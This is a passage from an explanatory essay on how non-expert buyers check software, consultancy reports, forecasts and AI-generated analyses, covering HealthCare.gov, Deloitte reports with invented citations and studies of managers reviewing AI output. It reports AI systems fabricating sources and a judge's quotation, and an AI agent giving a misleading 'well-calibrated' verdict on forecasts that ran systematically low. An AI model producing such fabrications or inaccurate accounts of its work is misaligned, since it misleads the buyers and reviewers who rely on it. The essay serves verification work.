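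HealthCare.gov was working 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month. By the time enrolment closed in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. For the following year, CMS cut about half of the features its managers had asked for and, five weeks before enrolment opened, stopped all code changes except repairs.

The evidence doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, because CMS made them all within a few weeks and added computing capacity as well. CGI Federal also said that it could improve the software quickly once the requirements stopped changing. The figures that improved measured what was easiest to see. In February 2014 the system still couldn't resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match official records. Auditors also found that it did not always validate a Social Security number entered at the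 end of the form instead of the beginning, which a visitor would have had no reason to suspect from the screen.

### What a client is able to control

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) argues that the way to control work depends on whether one can measure the result and whether one understands the process that produces it.

| | Result is easy to measure | Result is hard to measure |
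|---|---|---|
| Process is understood | Measure the result or watch the work | Watch the work |
| Process is not understood | Measure the result | Rely on shared norms |

Relying on shared norms means choosing people who already hold the right standards and trusting them to apply those standards when no one is watching. Ouchi's example is a research laboratory, where nobody can specify a discovery in advance or list the steps that lead to one.

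A lay software client is in the bottom row. Some of what the client wants is measurable, such as whether pages load within two seconds when 10,000 people are using the site, but it is much harder to measure whether a different company could extend the code in five years. The client can make as many requirements as possible measurable, and for the rest choose a supplier with good standards or hire somebody who understands the process. CMS had asked for documents that would let it monitor the work, but often nobody read them, and it couldn't measure the result until the parts were running together. The rescue introduced measurements, and putting mixed teams in one building probably encouraged shared standards too.

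Kirsch, Sambamurthy and colleagues (2002) applied this theory to clients in *Controlling Information Systems Development Projects*. They surveyed client liaisons, the employees who represent the client on a software project, and the project leaders they worked with. They treated the liaison's understanding of software development as one factor that affects which kind of control the liaison uses.

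In *Does Peripheral Knowledge Complement Control?*, a study of outsourced software projects, Tiwana and Keil (2007) found that clients' technical knowledge made it more effective to control the supplier by results, but not by prescribing the process. A plausible reason is that knowledgeable clients are better at specifying and testing what they want, while the supplier usually still knows more about how to produce it.

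In January 2012 CMS told CGI Federal, a contractor on HealthCare.gov, to use an unfamiliar type of database, although the company had warned that its staff lacked experience with it. Both sides later said that this choice caused problems for the rest of the project. But QSSI, another contractor, hired enough specialists and built the data hub on the same database without reporting such trouble. Staff at CMS and at the database company said CGI Federal never hired enough. CMS may have given a bad instruction, or CGI Federal may have carried out a workable one badly.

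### The client's own part in the work

Bettencourt and colleagues, whose study of expert services appeared in the first section, list seven things that good clients do, none of which requires the ability to program. These clients share information openly, help solve problems, tolerate small setbacks, accommodate the supplier's reasonable requests, promote the project within their own organisation, take part in governing it and put in personal effort.

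CMS failed at several of them. QSSI said it did not know that every visitor would have to pass through its accounts system. It had expected people to browse insurance plans without an account, using a tool that CMS called the "anonymous shopper", and therefore planned for too little traffic. CMS later confirmed that the tool would have required an account, and it had postponed the tool until after the launch anyway. An official with no technical knowledge could have prevented this misunderstanding by describing a visitor's path through the site to everyone building part of it.

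But a client who acts as a good partner, tolerating setbacks and promoting the project to colleagues, will find it harder to reject the result. HHS OIG describes staff at CMS who avoided passing on bad news, largely because they believed they would succeed in the end. They were also too busy working on the site to answer executives' questions.

*The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) found that people would pay more for a plain storage box or an origami figure if they had made it themselves. The origami makers valued their clumsy figures almost as highly as other people valued an expert's. *Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production* (Bendapudi and Leone, 2003) found that when a result was better than expected, customers who had helped to produce it were less satisfied with the company than customers who had not, apparently because they took some of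 the credit. Clients who take part in a project may therefore overrate the product and give the supplier too little credit. Neither study tested whether participants become worse at finding faults, which matters most when a client has to decide whether to accept software.

It is sensible to have someone who did not work on the project do the final check. At HealthCare.gov, though, anyone who tried to use the small account tool could see that it failed, even if they were loyal to the project.

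### A routine for a client who cannot program

18F, a group of technologists inside the US government, spent years helping public agencies buy software and published several guides with its advice. *De-risking Custom Technology Projects*, by Carnahan, Hart and Jaquith, is one of these guides, written for officials without a technical background. Its method also suits smaller clients. Suppose the shop owner hires a small firm to write a program that tracks her stock in the shop and her new online store.

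The shop owner's first step is to appoint a product owner, who decides what the developers should work on next and whether they have finished it. In a small business, she will fill this role herself. Carnahan and colleagues say product owners don't need to be strong technologists, but must know the users, the business and the rules it works under. They must also have the authority to make decisions quickly. 18F warns that the role is a full-time job that organisations often treat as an extra duty. CMS put its chief operating officer in charge of its project in early 2013, on top of her existing work, and never formally announced the appointment.

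Next, the shop owner and the developers divide the work into small pieces, each written as something a particular user needs to do, such as a shop assistant checking that a coat is in stock before promising it to a customer. They agree in advance how they will tell when each piece is finished, which 18F's *Working with a vendor development team* calls the "definition of done". For the stock check, it might require the count to be right within a minute of a sale, even if the shop's internet connection has failed and come back. The owner can write this because she knows how her shop works, and it is more useful than asking for a reliable program.

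The developers then work for two weeks and show her what they have built. She should insist on seeing working software and using it herself, because slides and progress reports can look convincing whatever state the code is in. If she sells three coats at the till, the online store should show three fewer. If she tries to return a coat that nobody bought, she may find a case the developers hadn't considered. Carnahan and colleagues estimate that a team of five to nine people costs $1 million to $2 million a year, so two weeks of misdirected work costs roughly $40,000 to $80,000. CMS spent far more than that before it discovered that CGI Federal couldn't deliver a simple accounts tool.

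The shop owner also needs written standards for what a demonstration can't show. Government clients put these in a quality assurance surveillance plan. Nyczepir reported in the technology news site FedScoop that 18F advised agencies to write this plan themselves and check the work against it at the end of every two-week cycle. The plan covers whether the developers have tested, secured and documented the code, and whether they based it on research with users. The shop owner can see whether each item is ticked, but a tick for testing means little if the developers tested only the easy cases.

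For that reason she needs an independent programmer to look at the code. 18F acknowledges that government agencies often lack the knowledge to assess code themselves. Its guidance allows an outside contractor to act as the client's technical lead, as long as that person is not on the developers' contract. A lay client will also find the review hard to judge, since a careless reviewer and a careful one may both report that everything looks fine. She could ask the reviewer to show her the worst fault they found and explain how it would affect her shop. She should also decide beforehand which findings will delay the launch, because CMS received many expert reviews but had no rule for acting on them.

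Finally, she should release the program to a few users before relying on it. She might run it in the shop for a month while still counting the stock by hand.

| Step | What a lay client can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Whether the developers are working on the right problem | Whether they are solving it competently |
| Two-week cycles | Whether promised features arrive | Shortcuts that will slow down later work |
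| Live demonstration | Whether a feature works for one person | What happens with heavy use or when other systems fail |
| Written standards | Whether the supplier reports a pass | Whether the tests behind the pass are any good |
| Independent review | Faults, in the words of an expert | Whatever the reviewer missed |
| Small release | Whether real users can do what they came to do | Rare faults, and those that appear only at full scale |

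The 18F guides contain recommendations from experienced advisers but don't compare projects that followed the method with projects that didn't. They put the success rate of large government software projects at only 13%. In the handbook by Carnahan and colleagues, the footnote to this figure refers to projects worth at least $6 million in Europe and the United States and does not mention government. The footnote also counts a project as successful only if it was satisfactory, on time and within budget, so a useful program that arrived late would count as a failure. Even an accurate failure rate would not show that the method prevents failure.

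Short development cycles help a client only if each one produces working software and someone can reject it. CGI Federal proposed to build HealthCare.gov in two-week cycles, as 18F recommends. But CMS often changed the requirements in the middle of a cycle, and the developers lacked the computing capacity to test each piece as they finished it. No single person had the authority to decide when a piece was done.

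### Contracts, screenshots and ratings

Carnahan and colleagues advise clients to pay for the developers' time instead of a finished system. The client then takes the same risk that CMS took, paying whether or not the software works. To limit that risk, they recommend keeping each contract small enough that the client would not hesitate to stop using the supplier. The client also owns all the code and documentation and receives them every two weeks, so another company can take over.

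A fixed price is less safe for a lay client than it looks, because the two sides have to agree in advance on what it includes, and a supplier who is losing money can spend less on the parts the client can't see. In *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) studied the contracts clients chose for 230 projects by 125 Indian software companies. Younger companies were more likely to work for a fixed price and bore more of the cost when a project overran. Clients were more willing to pay established companies by the hour. This suggests that clients who can't verify why a project overran rely on the supplier's reputation to decide who should bear the risk.

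Freelance platforms offer clients another way to check hourly bills. Upwork, formerly oDesk, keeps a work diary for hourly jobs that includes regular screenshots and a record of the freelancer's keyboard and mouse activity. The shop owner could use it to see that her programmer spent Tuesday afternoon in a code editor, but she couldn't tell whether the code was any good.

Clients seem to understand this limit. In *Effects of IT-Enabled Monitoring on Labor Contracting in Online Platforms*, Liang, Hong and Gu found that after a freelance platform introduced such monitoring, clients with hourly jobs cared less about a freelancer's reputation for effort but still cared about a reputation for ability.

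Clients usually judge a freelancer's ability by ratings from earlier clients, and ratings drift upwards. Filippas, Horton and Golden found in *Reputation Inflation* that average scores on a large freelance platform rose substantially over the years. Better work explained only part of the rise, as clients were also giving higher scores for work that satisfied them no more than before. A bad public rating can lose a freelancer future jobs, and many clients are uncomfortable doing that to someone they have worked with. The platform also collected private feedback, which was more critical. When it began to publish this feedback in aggregate, those scores started to rise too.

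Even honest ratings of software work are limited because clients usually give them when the job ends. By then they know whether the programmer was friendly and punctual and whether the program runs, but they may not find out for another year whether anyone else can maintain it. A client may learn more from a small paid trial, if they can test the result in their own business, than from the difference between 4.8 and 4.9 stars.

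## Governments that buy reports and AI systems

A government department can't test a report the way a software buyer can run a program to see whether it breaks. It can only read the report, and a report with invented sources reads much like one with real sources.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the news site CFO Dive. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes Deloitte's job as comparing the system with the department's policies and business rules. The department published the 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website that month.

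### What a legal scholar noticed

Deloitte found widespread problems with the penalty system. In August, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, criticized Deloitte's report, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* says he noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field, so he immediately concluded that an AI system had almost certainly made it up.

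Rudge found up to 20 errors, including citations of academic papers that did not exist and a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judge. He considered the quotation the most serious error because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

The department published a corrected version on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. Deloitte also disclosed in the new version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's language models.

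Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. This was A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing. A department spokesperson separately told CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000. Some accounts give the refund as A$440,000, but that was the price of the whole contract. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, had called for Deloitte to repay the full price.

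### Checks that needed no expertise

Rudge noticed the invented book because he knew what Crawford writes about. The same entry would have looked plausible to an official in the employment department, since Crawford is a real professor. A long reference list also makes it look as if the consultants have done their reading. Rudge complained that they had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy".

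But the department didn't need Rudge's knowledge to find this error. Anyone can check whether a book exists before paying for the report that cites it. Checking a source thoroughly takes five steps, and they become harder as they go on:

1. Find the source in a library catalogue, on the publisher's website or in a database of court judgments.
2. Compare the author, title and year with those in the report.
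3. Search the source for any words that the report quotes.
4. Read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim.
5. Find out whether it is the right source to rely on, or whether a later judgment or a better study contradicts it.

A junior official with no legal training can do the first three steps. The fourth takes careful reading and sometimes technical knowledge, and the fifth usually takes a specialist. The book attributed to Crawford fails at the first step, and the words attributed to the judge fail at the third.

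Some real sources, such as unpublished papers and old government reports, are hard to find. The official can ask the consultants for a copy, which they should have if they relied on the source.

The official doesn't have to check every source. If one source in ten is invented, a random sample of 20 from a long list will miss all the invented ones about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20), and a sample of 30 will miss them about 4% of the time. Checking 30 sources at ten minutes each would take five hours, for a report that cost A$440,000. It also makes sense to check the sources behind the most important claims, such as any quotation from a judge. Once one source turns out to be invented, the official can stop sampling, and the consultants should recheck the whole list at their own expense.

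The department may have assumed that Deloitte had done all this. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department couldn't tell from the finished report whether anyone at Deloitte had reviewed it, which is a case of what Arrow called hidden action. The finance department, which oversees government spending, told the Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media. The errors were exposed because the report was published and specialists read it for free. Many consultancy reports stay inside the organisation that paid for them, so outside specialists never read them.

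### Whether the rest of the report can stand

The department said that neither the substance of the report nor its recommendations had changed. This reply has some merit, because much of the review compared a computer system with the rules it was supposed to follow, and an invented law book doesn't affect whether the software applies those rules correctly. The department's staff also knew the system, so they might have noticed if Deloitte had described it wrongly.

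An invented citation shows that nobody opened that source before delivering the report, and the same consultants may have been just as careless elsewhere. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20 of 100 reports contain a serious error of analysis, and that invented sources appear in 6 of those 20 but in only 4 of the 80 sound ones. A buyer should put the chance of a serious error at 20% before looking at the references, and at 60% after finding an invented source, because 6 of the 10 reports with invented sources are flawed. Finding an invented source raises the chance of a serious error whenever careless citation and careless analysis tend to go together, which seems likely.

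How much of the report a buyer should doubt depends on how the consultants used each deleted source. If they reached a conclusion from the department's own records and added a reference afterwards, the conclusion can still hold without it. If they relied on a judge's words to decide what the law requires, the argument is incomplete without the quotation. A buyer can test this without expertise by finding the sentence that each deleted reference supported and checking what supports it now. If the sentence matters and has no other source, the buyer should trace which recommendations depend on it.

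The unchanged recommendations are little evidence that the report was right, because if Deloitte corrected the references without redoing the analysis, the recommendations would have stayed the same either way. Deloitte had checked its own report, and the department, which had commissioned and published it, had reasons to want it to stand. In its apology, Deloitte did not limit the failure of review to the footnotes. The October version also needed further corrections, and the department replaced it on 3 February 2026. None of this proves that the recommendations were wrong, but the department needed an independent reviewer to support its claim that they were right.

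### A health plan and a ship

Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte's Canadian firm just under C$1.6 million, in eight instalments, for a plan to deal with the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The government released the 526-page plan in May 2025. In November the *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the plan cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One of them, the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six people named as her co-authors.

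Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It had not used AI to write the report, it said, only "selectively" to support some of the research citations. That defence is weaker than the one in Australia, because the *Independent* found that the consultants had used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. A health official who reads that a recruitment incentive is good value needs to know which study measured this. If the study doesn't exist, someone has to find another or withdraw the conclusion.

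The stakes were much higher in a 2026 case, although the report was produced internally, not bought. In the spring, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to respond, according to unnamed sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Service members were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials realised the claim was false, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Somebody had used a chatbot to help produce the report, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. As with the Australian report, a later reader had to discover the mistake, but here there were hours or days to do it instead of months.

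### Predictions sold to the military

Some deliverables have no footnotes for a buyer to check. Rhombus Power, a Californian company, sells the US military an AI system that it says can predict world events. The company says the system has predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border, often weeks ahead. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, published an investigation of the company, *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*.

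POGO alleges that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised, citing emails, military assessments, and accounts from former employees and government officials. It reports that retired generals and former officials introduced the company to commanders, and that military officials warned Rhombus staff several times to stop bypassing the normal contracting process. Staff in at least one command believed the company was using its connections with senior leaders to cover up product failures. A former Rhombus vice president has sued the company, accusing it of mishandling classified information to exaggerate what its products could do. A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated the former vice president's allegations and found no evidence to corroborate them.

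Whether or not these allegations are true, a commander would have found it hard to judge the product. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, explains part of the difficulty. Buyers can assess a system that describes the present by checking its data quality and performance. These checks help least with predictions, because nobody knows in advance whether they are true. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether a plan was good, since one that failed may have been the best available.

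Buyers without a good way to check a product are likely to rely on the reputation of whoever recommends it. Rhombus had unusually many respected supporters, including its adviser Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who wrote in 2023 that the company was helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. A respected adviser can tell a commander that a company is worth a meeting, but may know no more than the commander about how often the company's predictions come true.

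The company's best-known success shows why buyers need the original record. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the system forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine months ahead, "almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he said the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* describes a forecast with 80% certainty that was accurate to within a day. A dated copy of the original forecast would show which account is right. A buyer would also need to compare the forecast with what other people expected, because US officials were already warning publicly in December 2021 that Russia might attack early in the new year.

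### How to score a forecaster

A buyer can test predictions without understanding how the supplier makes them. The buyer needs a list of questions, a record of the answers and some arithmetic.

The questions must have answers that nobody can dispute later. Whether North Korea will launch a ballistic missile between Monday and Sunday is a suitable question if both sides agree whose announcement will decide whether a launch took place. Whether tension will rise on the Korean peninsula is not, because almost anything could count as tension. The buyer should choose the questions, since a supplier could pick easy ones. The supplier then gives a probability for each, and the buyer stores the dated answers where the supplier can't change them.

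Once the outcomes are known, the buyer can calculate a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each question, the buyer takes the supplier's probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes worsen the score sharply.

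The score means little until the buyer compares it with a simple baseline. Suppose launches happened in 20% of weeks in previous years. A clerk with no special knowledge could forecast 20% every week. Two companies competing for a contract then forecast the next 100 weeks, and launches occur in 20 of them. Company A gives a 60% chance of a launch in 25 of the weeks, 15 of which have launches, and a 5% chance in the other 75. Company B gives a 90% chance in 50 of the weeks, 18 of which have launches, and a 10% chance in the other 50.

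| | Launches it expected | Weeks it got right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.160 |
| Company A | 15 of 20 | 85% | 0.107 |
| Company B | 18 of 20 | 66% | 0.282 |

The second and third columns treat any forecast above 50% as a prediction that a launch will happen. Company B can make the most impressive sales pitch because it predicted 18 of the 20 launches, but it also raised 32 false alarms, and its score is much worse than the clerk's. Company A's score is a third better than the clerk's, so its forecasts contain useful information.

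The clerk is right in 80% of the weeks without predicting a single launch, so a high accuracy rate alone doesn't show skill. Roy has said that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions his company's system made in 2023 were accurate. That is 78%, which may be excellent or worthless depending on how hard the questions were. With so many predictions, a company can also easily find some that look remarkable afterwards.

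This method works best for events that happen often. A buyer can tell a good supplier from a bad one using a hundred weeks of missile forecasts, but nobody can estimate a company's skill at predicting invasions from one invasion. The best a buyer can do is score the company on similar but more frequent events, such as troop movements, though skill at predicting these may not carry over to invasions. Warnings can also change what happens. If a government moves its ships because of a forecast and the attack never comes, the forecast counts as wrong even though it may have been useful.

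Testing the system on past events is quicker than testing it on future ones, but the evidence is weaker. The supplier may have adjusted the system until it got those events right, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of them. A buyer with more time can ask for weekly forecasts for six months before signing a large contract. A company that is confident in its product has little reason to refuse, so a refusal is some evidence that it lacks that confidence.

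### What public buyers now require

Governments have begun to write rules for these purchases, and most start with disclosure. The UK's Procurement Policy Note 017, guidance published in February 2025, gives public bodies questions to ask bidders about whether they used AI to write the bid or will use it to do the work. The answers are for information only and don't count towards a bid's score. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses for departments, including some that require suppliers to seek approval before using AI in their services and to keep records of that use. In the US, the General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, proposed a clause (552.239-7001) in March 2026 that would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use in their work and bar them from training AI models on government data.

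A buyer who learns that a supplier used AI knows that some kinds of error are more likely, but not where they are. Disclosure will also become less useful as more suppliers use AI, because a statement that appears in every report can't help buyers choose which reports to check. Deloitte Canada's statement that it had used AI "selectively", for example, leaves the buyer with most of the checking. A more useful disclosure would list which sections or references the AI system produced and who checked each of them. As in Erlei's markets, disclosure also needs enforcement, because a careless supplier gains by not disclosing.

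The US rules go further for AI systems that agencies use themselves. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Both are binding, unlike the British guidance and the Australian clauses. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, with tests that reflect the conditions it will face. If the supplier won't reveal the code or the model, the agency must test the system from outside, for example by giving it cases and observing what it does.

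This is also good advice for lay buyers, because it doesn't require them to understand the system. An employment department could take 200 old penalty cases decided by its experienced staff and compare their decisions with the system's. The supplier shouldn't see the cases beforehand. As with the shop owner's code review, the department should set its acceptance criteria before the test, including how many wrong penalties it will tolerate. The criteria for a consultancy report might be that every source exists and every quotation is accurate. For a forecasting service, the buyer could require a better Brier score than the clerk's over six months.

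A system that passes can still get worse, because suppliers update their models, sometimes without the buyer noticing, and the cases change. M-25-21 therefore requires agencies to keep monitoring high-impact systems, and M-25-22 directs them to write contracts that allow it. The simplest way to monitor a system is to keep the 200 cases secret, run them again after each update, and add recent ones. A third OMB memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires contracts for language models to cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

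These rules would not have covered all the cases in this section. A consultancy report is not usually a high-impact AI system, even if the consultants used AI to write it. Both April memoranda also exempt national security systems, which probably excludes much of what a company like Rhombus sells. A military command can still choose to write the same tests into its contract.

There is little evidence about whether buyers who follow these rules and clauses accept fewer flawed deliverables. HealthCare.gov is a reason for caution, since its contract required a quality plan that officials didn't use. A government could test a new rule by adding a few invented sources to reports, with the consultants' knowledge, and counting how often officials catch them before and after the rule takes effect.

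Even if invented sources had only a one in ten chance of being discovered, Deloitte's expected refund would have been nearly A$9,800, which is probably more than it costs to have a junior consultant look up every reference. If so, Deloitte had good financial reasons to check, even without counting the damage to its reputation, but it did not. Carelessness seems a better explanation than a calculated risk, and a larger refund may not do much to prevent carelessness. A condition for payment might do more, such as requiring the supplier to hand over a copy of every source with the quoted passages marked.

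The timing of payment matters too. Deloitte had to repay its final instalment because the department had paid it before critics pointed out the errors in August. Holding the money back for two months after publishing the report would have avoided the need for a refund. In Newfoundland and Labrador, a two-month delay would have ended in July, four months before anyone reported the invented papers.

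## Marketing managers who review an AI's data analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in data analyses that an AI system had completed without their involvement. These buyers had only a written account of what the AI had done. Unlike the Australian officials, they had no footnotes to look up, and they had no record of past forecasts to score.

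Virk and Liu recruited 10 people for a first survey and another 18 for a second, all in the US or UK. Participants had degrees and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. The data covered 27 weeks of marketing and sales at a hypothetical TV company. For each of eight tasks, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in plain language. The researchers hid the code and edited the explanations to match it, so participants had to judge the approach but not the programming.

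Every analysis had at least one flaw. The researchers classed a flaw as serious if missing it could directly lead to a bad decision.

| Task | Example of a flaw | Knowledge that would expose it | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add variables that help predict sales | No variable for the delayed effects of marketing | Data science or marketing | No |
| 2. Choose the best model for predicting sales | The error figure is hard to interpret | Data science or general critical thinking | Yes |
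| 3. Adjust the drivers of sales to maximise them | "Optimises" a competitor's online advertising | Marketing | Yes |
| 4. Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Data science or general critical thinking | Yes |
| 5. Explain why weeks with similar marketing differ | Mentions outside factors but doesn't discuss any, such as holidays | Data science or marketing | No |
| 6. Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compares sales only with the same week's marketing | Data science | Yes |
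| 7. Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing | No |
| 8. Estimate the effect of more promotions | Assumes that returns never diminish | Data science or marketing | Yes |

The conditions encouraged careful reading. Each task had a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before they listed its shortcomings, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Few real buyers are told so clearly that the work may contain mistakes.

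### What the managers missed

Participants in the first survey found valid flaws, and roughly seven in ten of these involved data science, in which they had no training. But they caught no flaw consistently. Many were noticed by only one person, and some of the serious ones were noticed by nobody. A company that relied on a single manager's review would have caught different flaws depending on which manager it asked.

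Many participants judged the method in general terms. In the second task, the AI compared two models and recommended the better one. A marketing associate approved of the comparison but didn't ask whether either model was any good. Some criticisms were wrong, such as the suggestion that the AI should have used more of the data to test a model than to build it.

Ignorance of statistics doesn't explain everything the participants missed. Most failed to notice that the AI had explained peaks in sales without considering holidays. They almost certainly knew that holidays affect sales, but didn't think of it while reading about statistical methods. Virk and Liu don't class this flaw as serious, although a manager who credits an advertising campaign with a Christmas peak could waste a lot of money repeating the campaign in February.

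Another of their examples, from the third task, is less convincing. The AI limited its analysis to levels of advertising and other drivers of sales that the company had already tried. Nobody objected, although spending more than ever before is an obvious way to raise sales. But the limit was arguably sensible, because the task had asked for "reasonable ranges" and the AI was using a random forest, which predicts by averaging past results and so can't forecast sales above the highest in its data.

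### An error figure that a manager can read

The AI recommended the random forest because its mean squared error, about 133.9 million, was lower than the other model's. This figure is the average of the squared errors in the model's sales predictions for weeks that were held back when it was built. It is in squared units of sales, which are hard for a manager to interpret.

The square root of 133.9 million is about 11,570, and this is in ordinary units of sales. It is roughly how far the model's predictions miss by, with large misses counting for more than small ones. A manager can compare it with a typical week. Virk and Liu don't give the company's typical sales, so the weekly figures here are made up:

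| Sales in a typical week | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 12% |
| 500,000 | 2% |

A manager who sells 20,000 a week can reject this model without knowing what a random forest is. For a manager who sells 100,000 a week, it helps to compare the model with a crude forecast, like the clerk's in the missile example. The simplest such forecast predicts average sales every week, and its typical error is the standard deviation of weekly sales, which a spreadsheet can calculate. If that is 12,000, the AI's model is barely more accurate than predicting the average.

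The manager can also ask how many weeks the AI used to test the model. It held back a fifth of the 27 weeks, so the error figure comes from five or six weeks. The code that Virk and Liu reproduce picks these weeks at random from the whole period, so the model has usually been trained on the weeks on either side, which makes the test easier than forecasting next month. The plain-language account didn't mention this. It would be fairer to build the model on the earlier weeks and test it on the last six.

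A buyer who doesn't know what a square root is can ask the AI how far off its predictions typically are, in units of sales, and compare that with sales in an average week. A chart of predicted and actual sales would also show the error, and some participants wanted one. A chief marketing officer complained that without data or an illustration, "we're just supposed to trust the results".

Replacing the number with a verdict in words is riskier. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Amazon that analysed delivery-time forecasts. The agent called forecasts "well-calibrated" when the data showed that they were systematically too low. The human reviewer knew the business but not this measure, and accepted the agent's reading in four test cases. Overall, the reviewers wrongly passed nine of 72 cases, and noticed only after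 an automated check flagged them. A count of how many deliveries took longer than forecast would have been easier to judge than the term "well-calibrated".

### Flaws of omission

Participants noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. In the first task, for example, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, explains why omissions are hard to catch. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in a document points to a relevant judgment that it leaves out. According to the paper, the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

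Some omissions leave a clue. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 employees of a large technology company, from designers to data scientists, to review a plan and a finished analysis without help from AI. Both were about how staff used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The researchers had planted eight defects.

Fourteen people noticed that the analysis threw out the records of anyone who hadn't used Copilot, which left no comparison group. Twelve noticed that it relied on a single measure of use, and twelve that it compared organisations but not job levels. Readers could see these last two omissions because the analysis had loaded the other measures and the job levels. Nobody noticed that the write-up never stated its main result, which was that the correlations were almost exactly zero. The text instead explained what a negative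 correlation would have meant, so readers had to compare it with the numbers to spot the problem.

Before opening a deliverable, a buyer can list what it should contain, as a reminder to check for omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a similar idea on AI systems that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. When asked to find any problems, the systems did little better than chance at detecting omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

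Some people may have this weakness more than others. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors, perhaps because they already know what a medical note should contain.

The shop owner has no such training in forecasts, but she knows what happened in her shop. Before reading the AI agent's report, she could write down the month of repairs, the returned goods, the new competitor and Christmas, and then look for each one in it. This takes ten minutes but won't reveal a missing statistical test. The evidence from medical notes concerns AI systems, so the benefit to a lay buyer is an educated guess.

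### Numbered steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu used their second survey to test two ways of helping readers. They suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in paragraphs of text, so they listed the decisions as numbered steps. They also suspected that readers struggled to imagine what else the AI could have done. Each participant therefore reviewed four analyses with only the numbered steps and four that also gave two alternatives for each step.

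The clearest difference was in the pricing task, where the AI tested $1,000 instead of the whole range from $800 to $1,200:

| Format | People who noticed |
|---|---|
| Original text | 5 of 10 |
| Numbered steps | 8 of 9 |
| Numbered steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The flaw in the AI's analysis was simple enough for anybody to understand, and a short numbered step made it easy to see. The alternatives were mostly other statistical methods, which participants found hard to evaluate and which probably distracted them from the flaw. A marketing manager said that the alternatives covered methodology, while decision-makers wanted recommendations and visual reports.

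Yet participants found the most flaws with alternatives in tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, even though the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. In the first table, the example for three of those tasks is something the AI left out, such as delayed effects or holidays. For tasks 2, 4 and 8, where numbered steps alone worked better, the example is something the AI did or reported. Numbered steps may help readers examine what the analysis contains, while alternatives may remind them that the AI could have considered something else.

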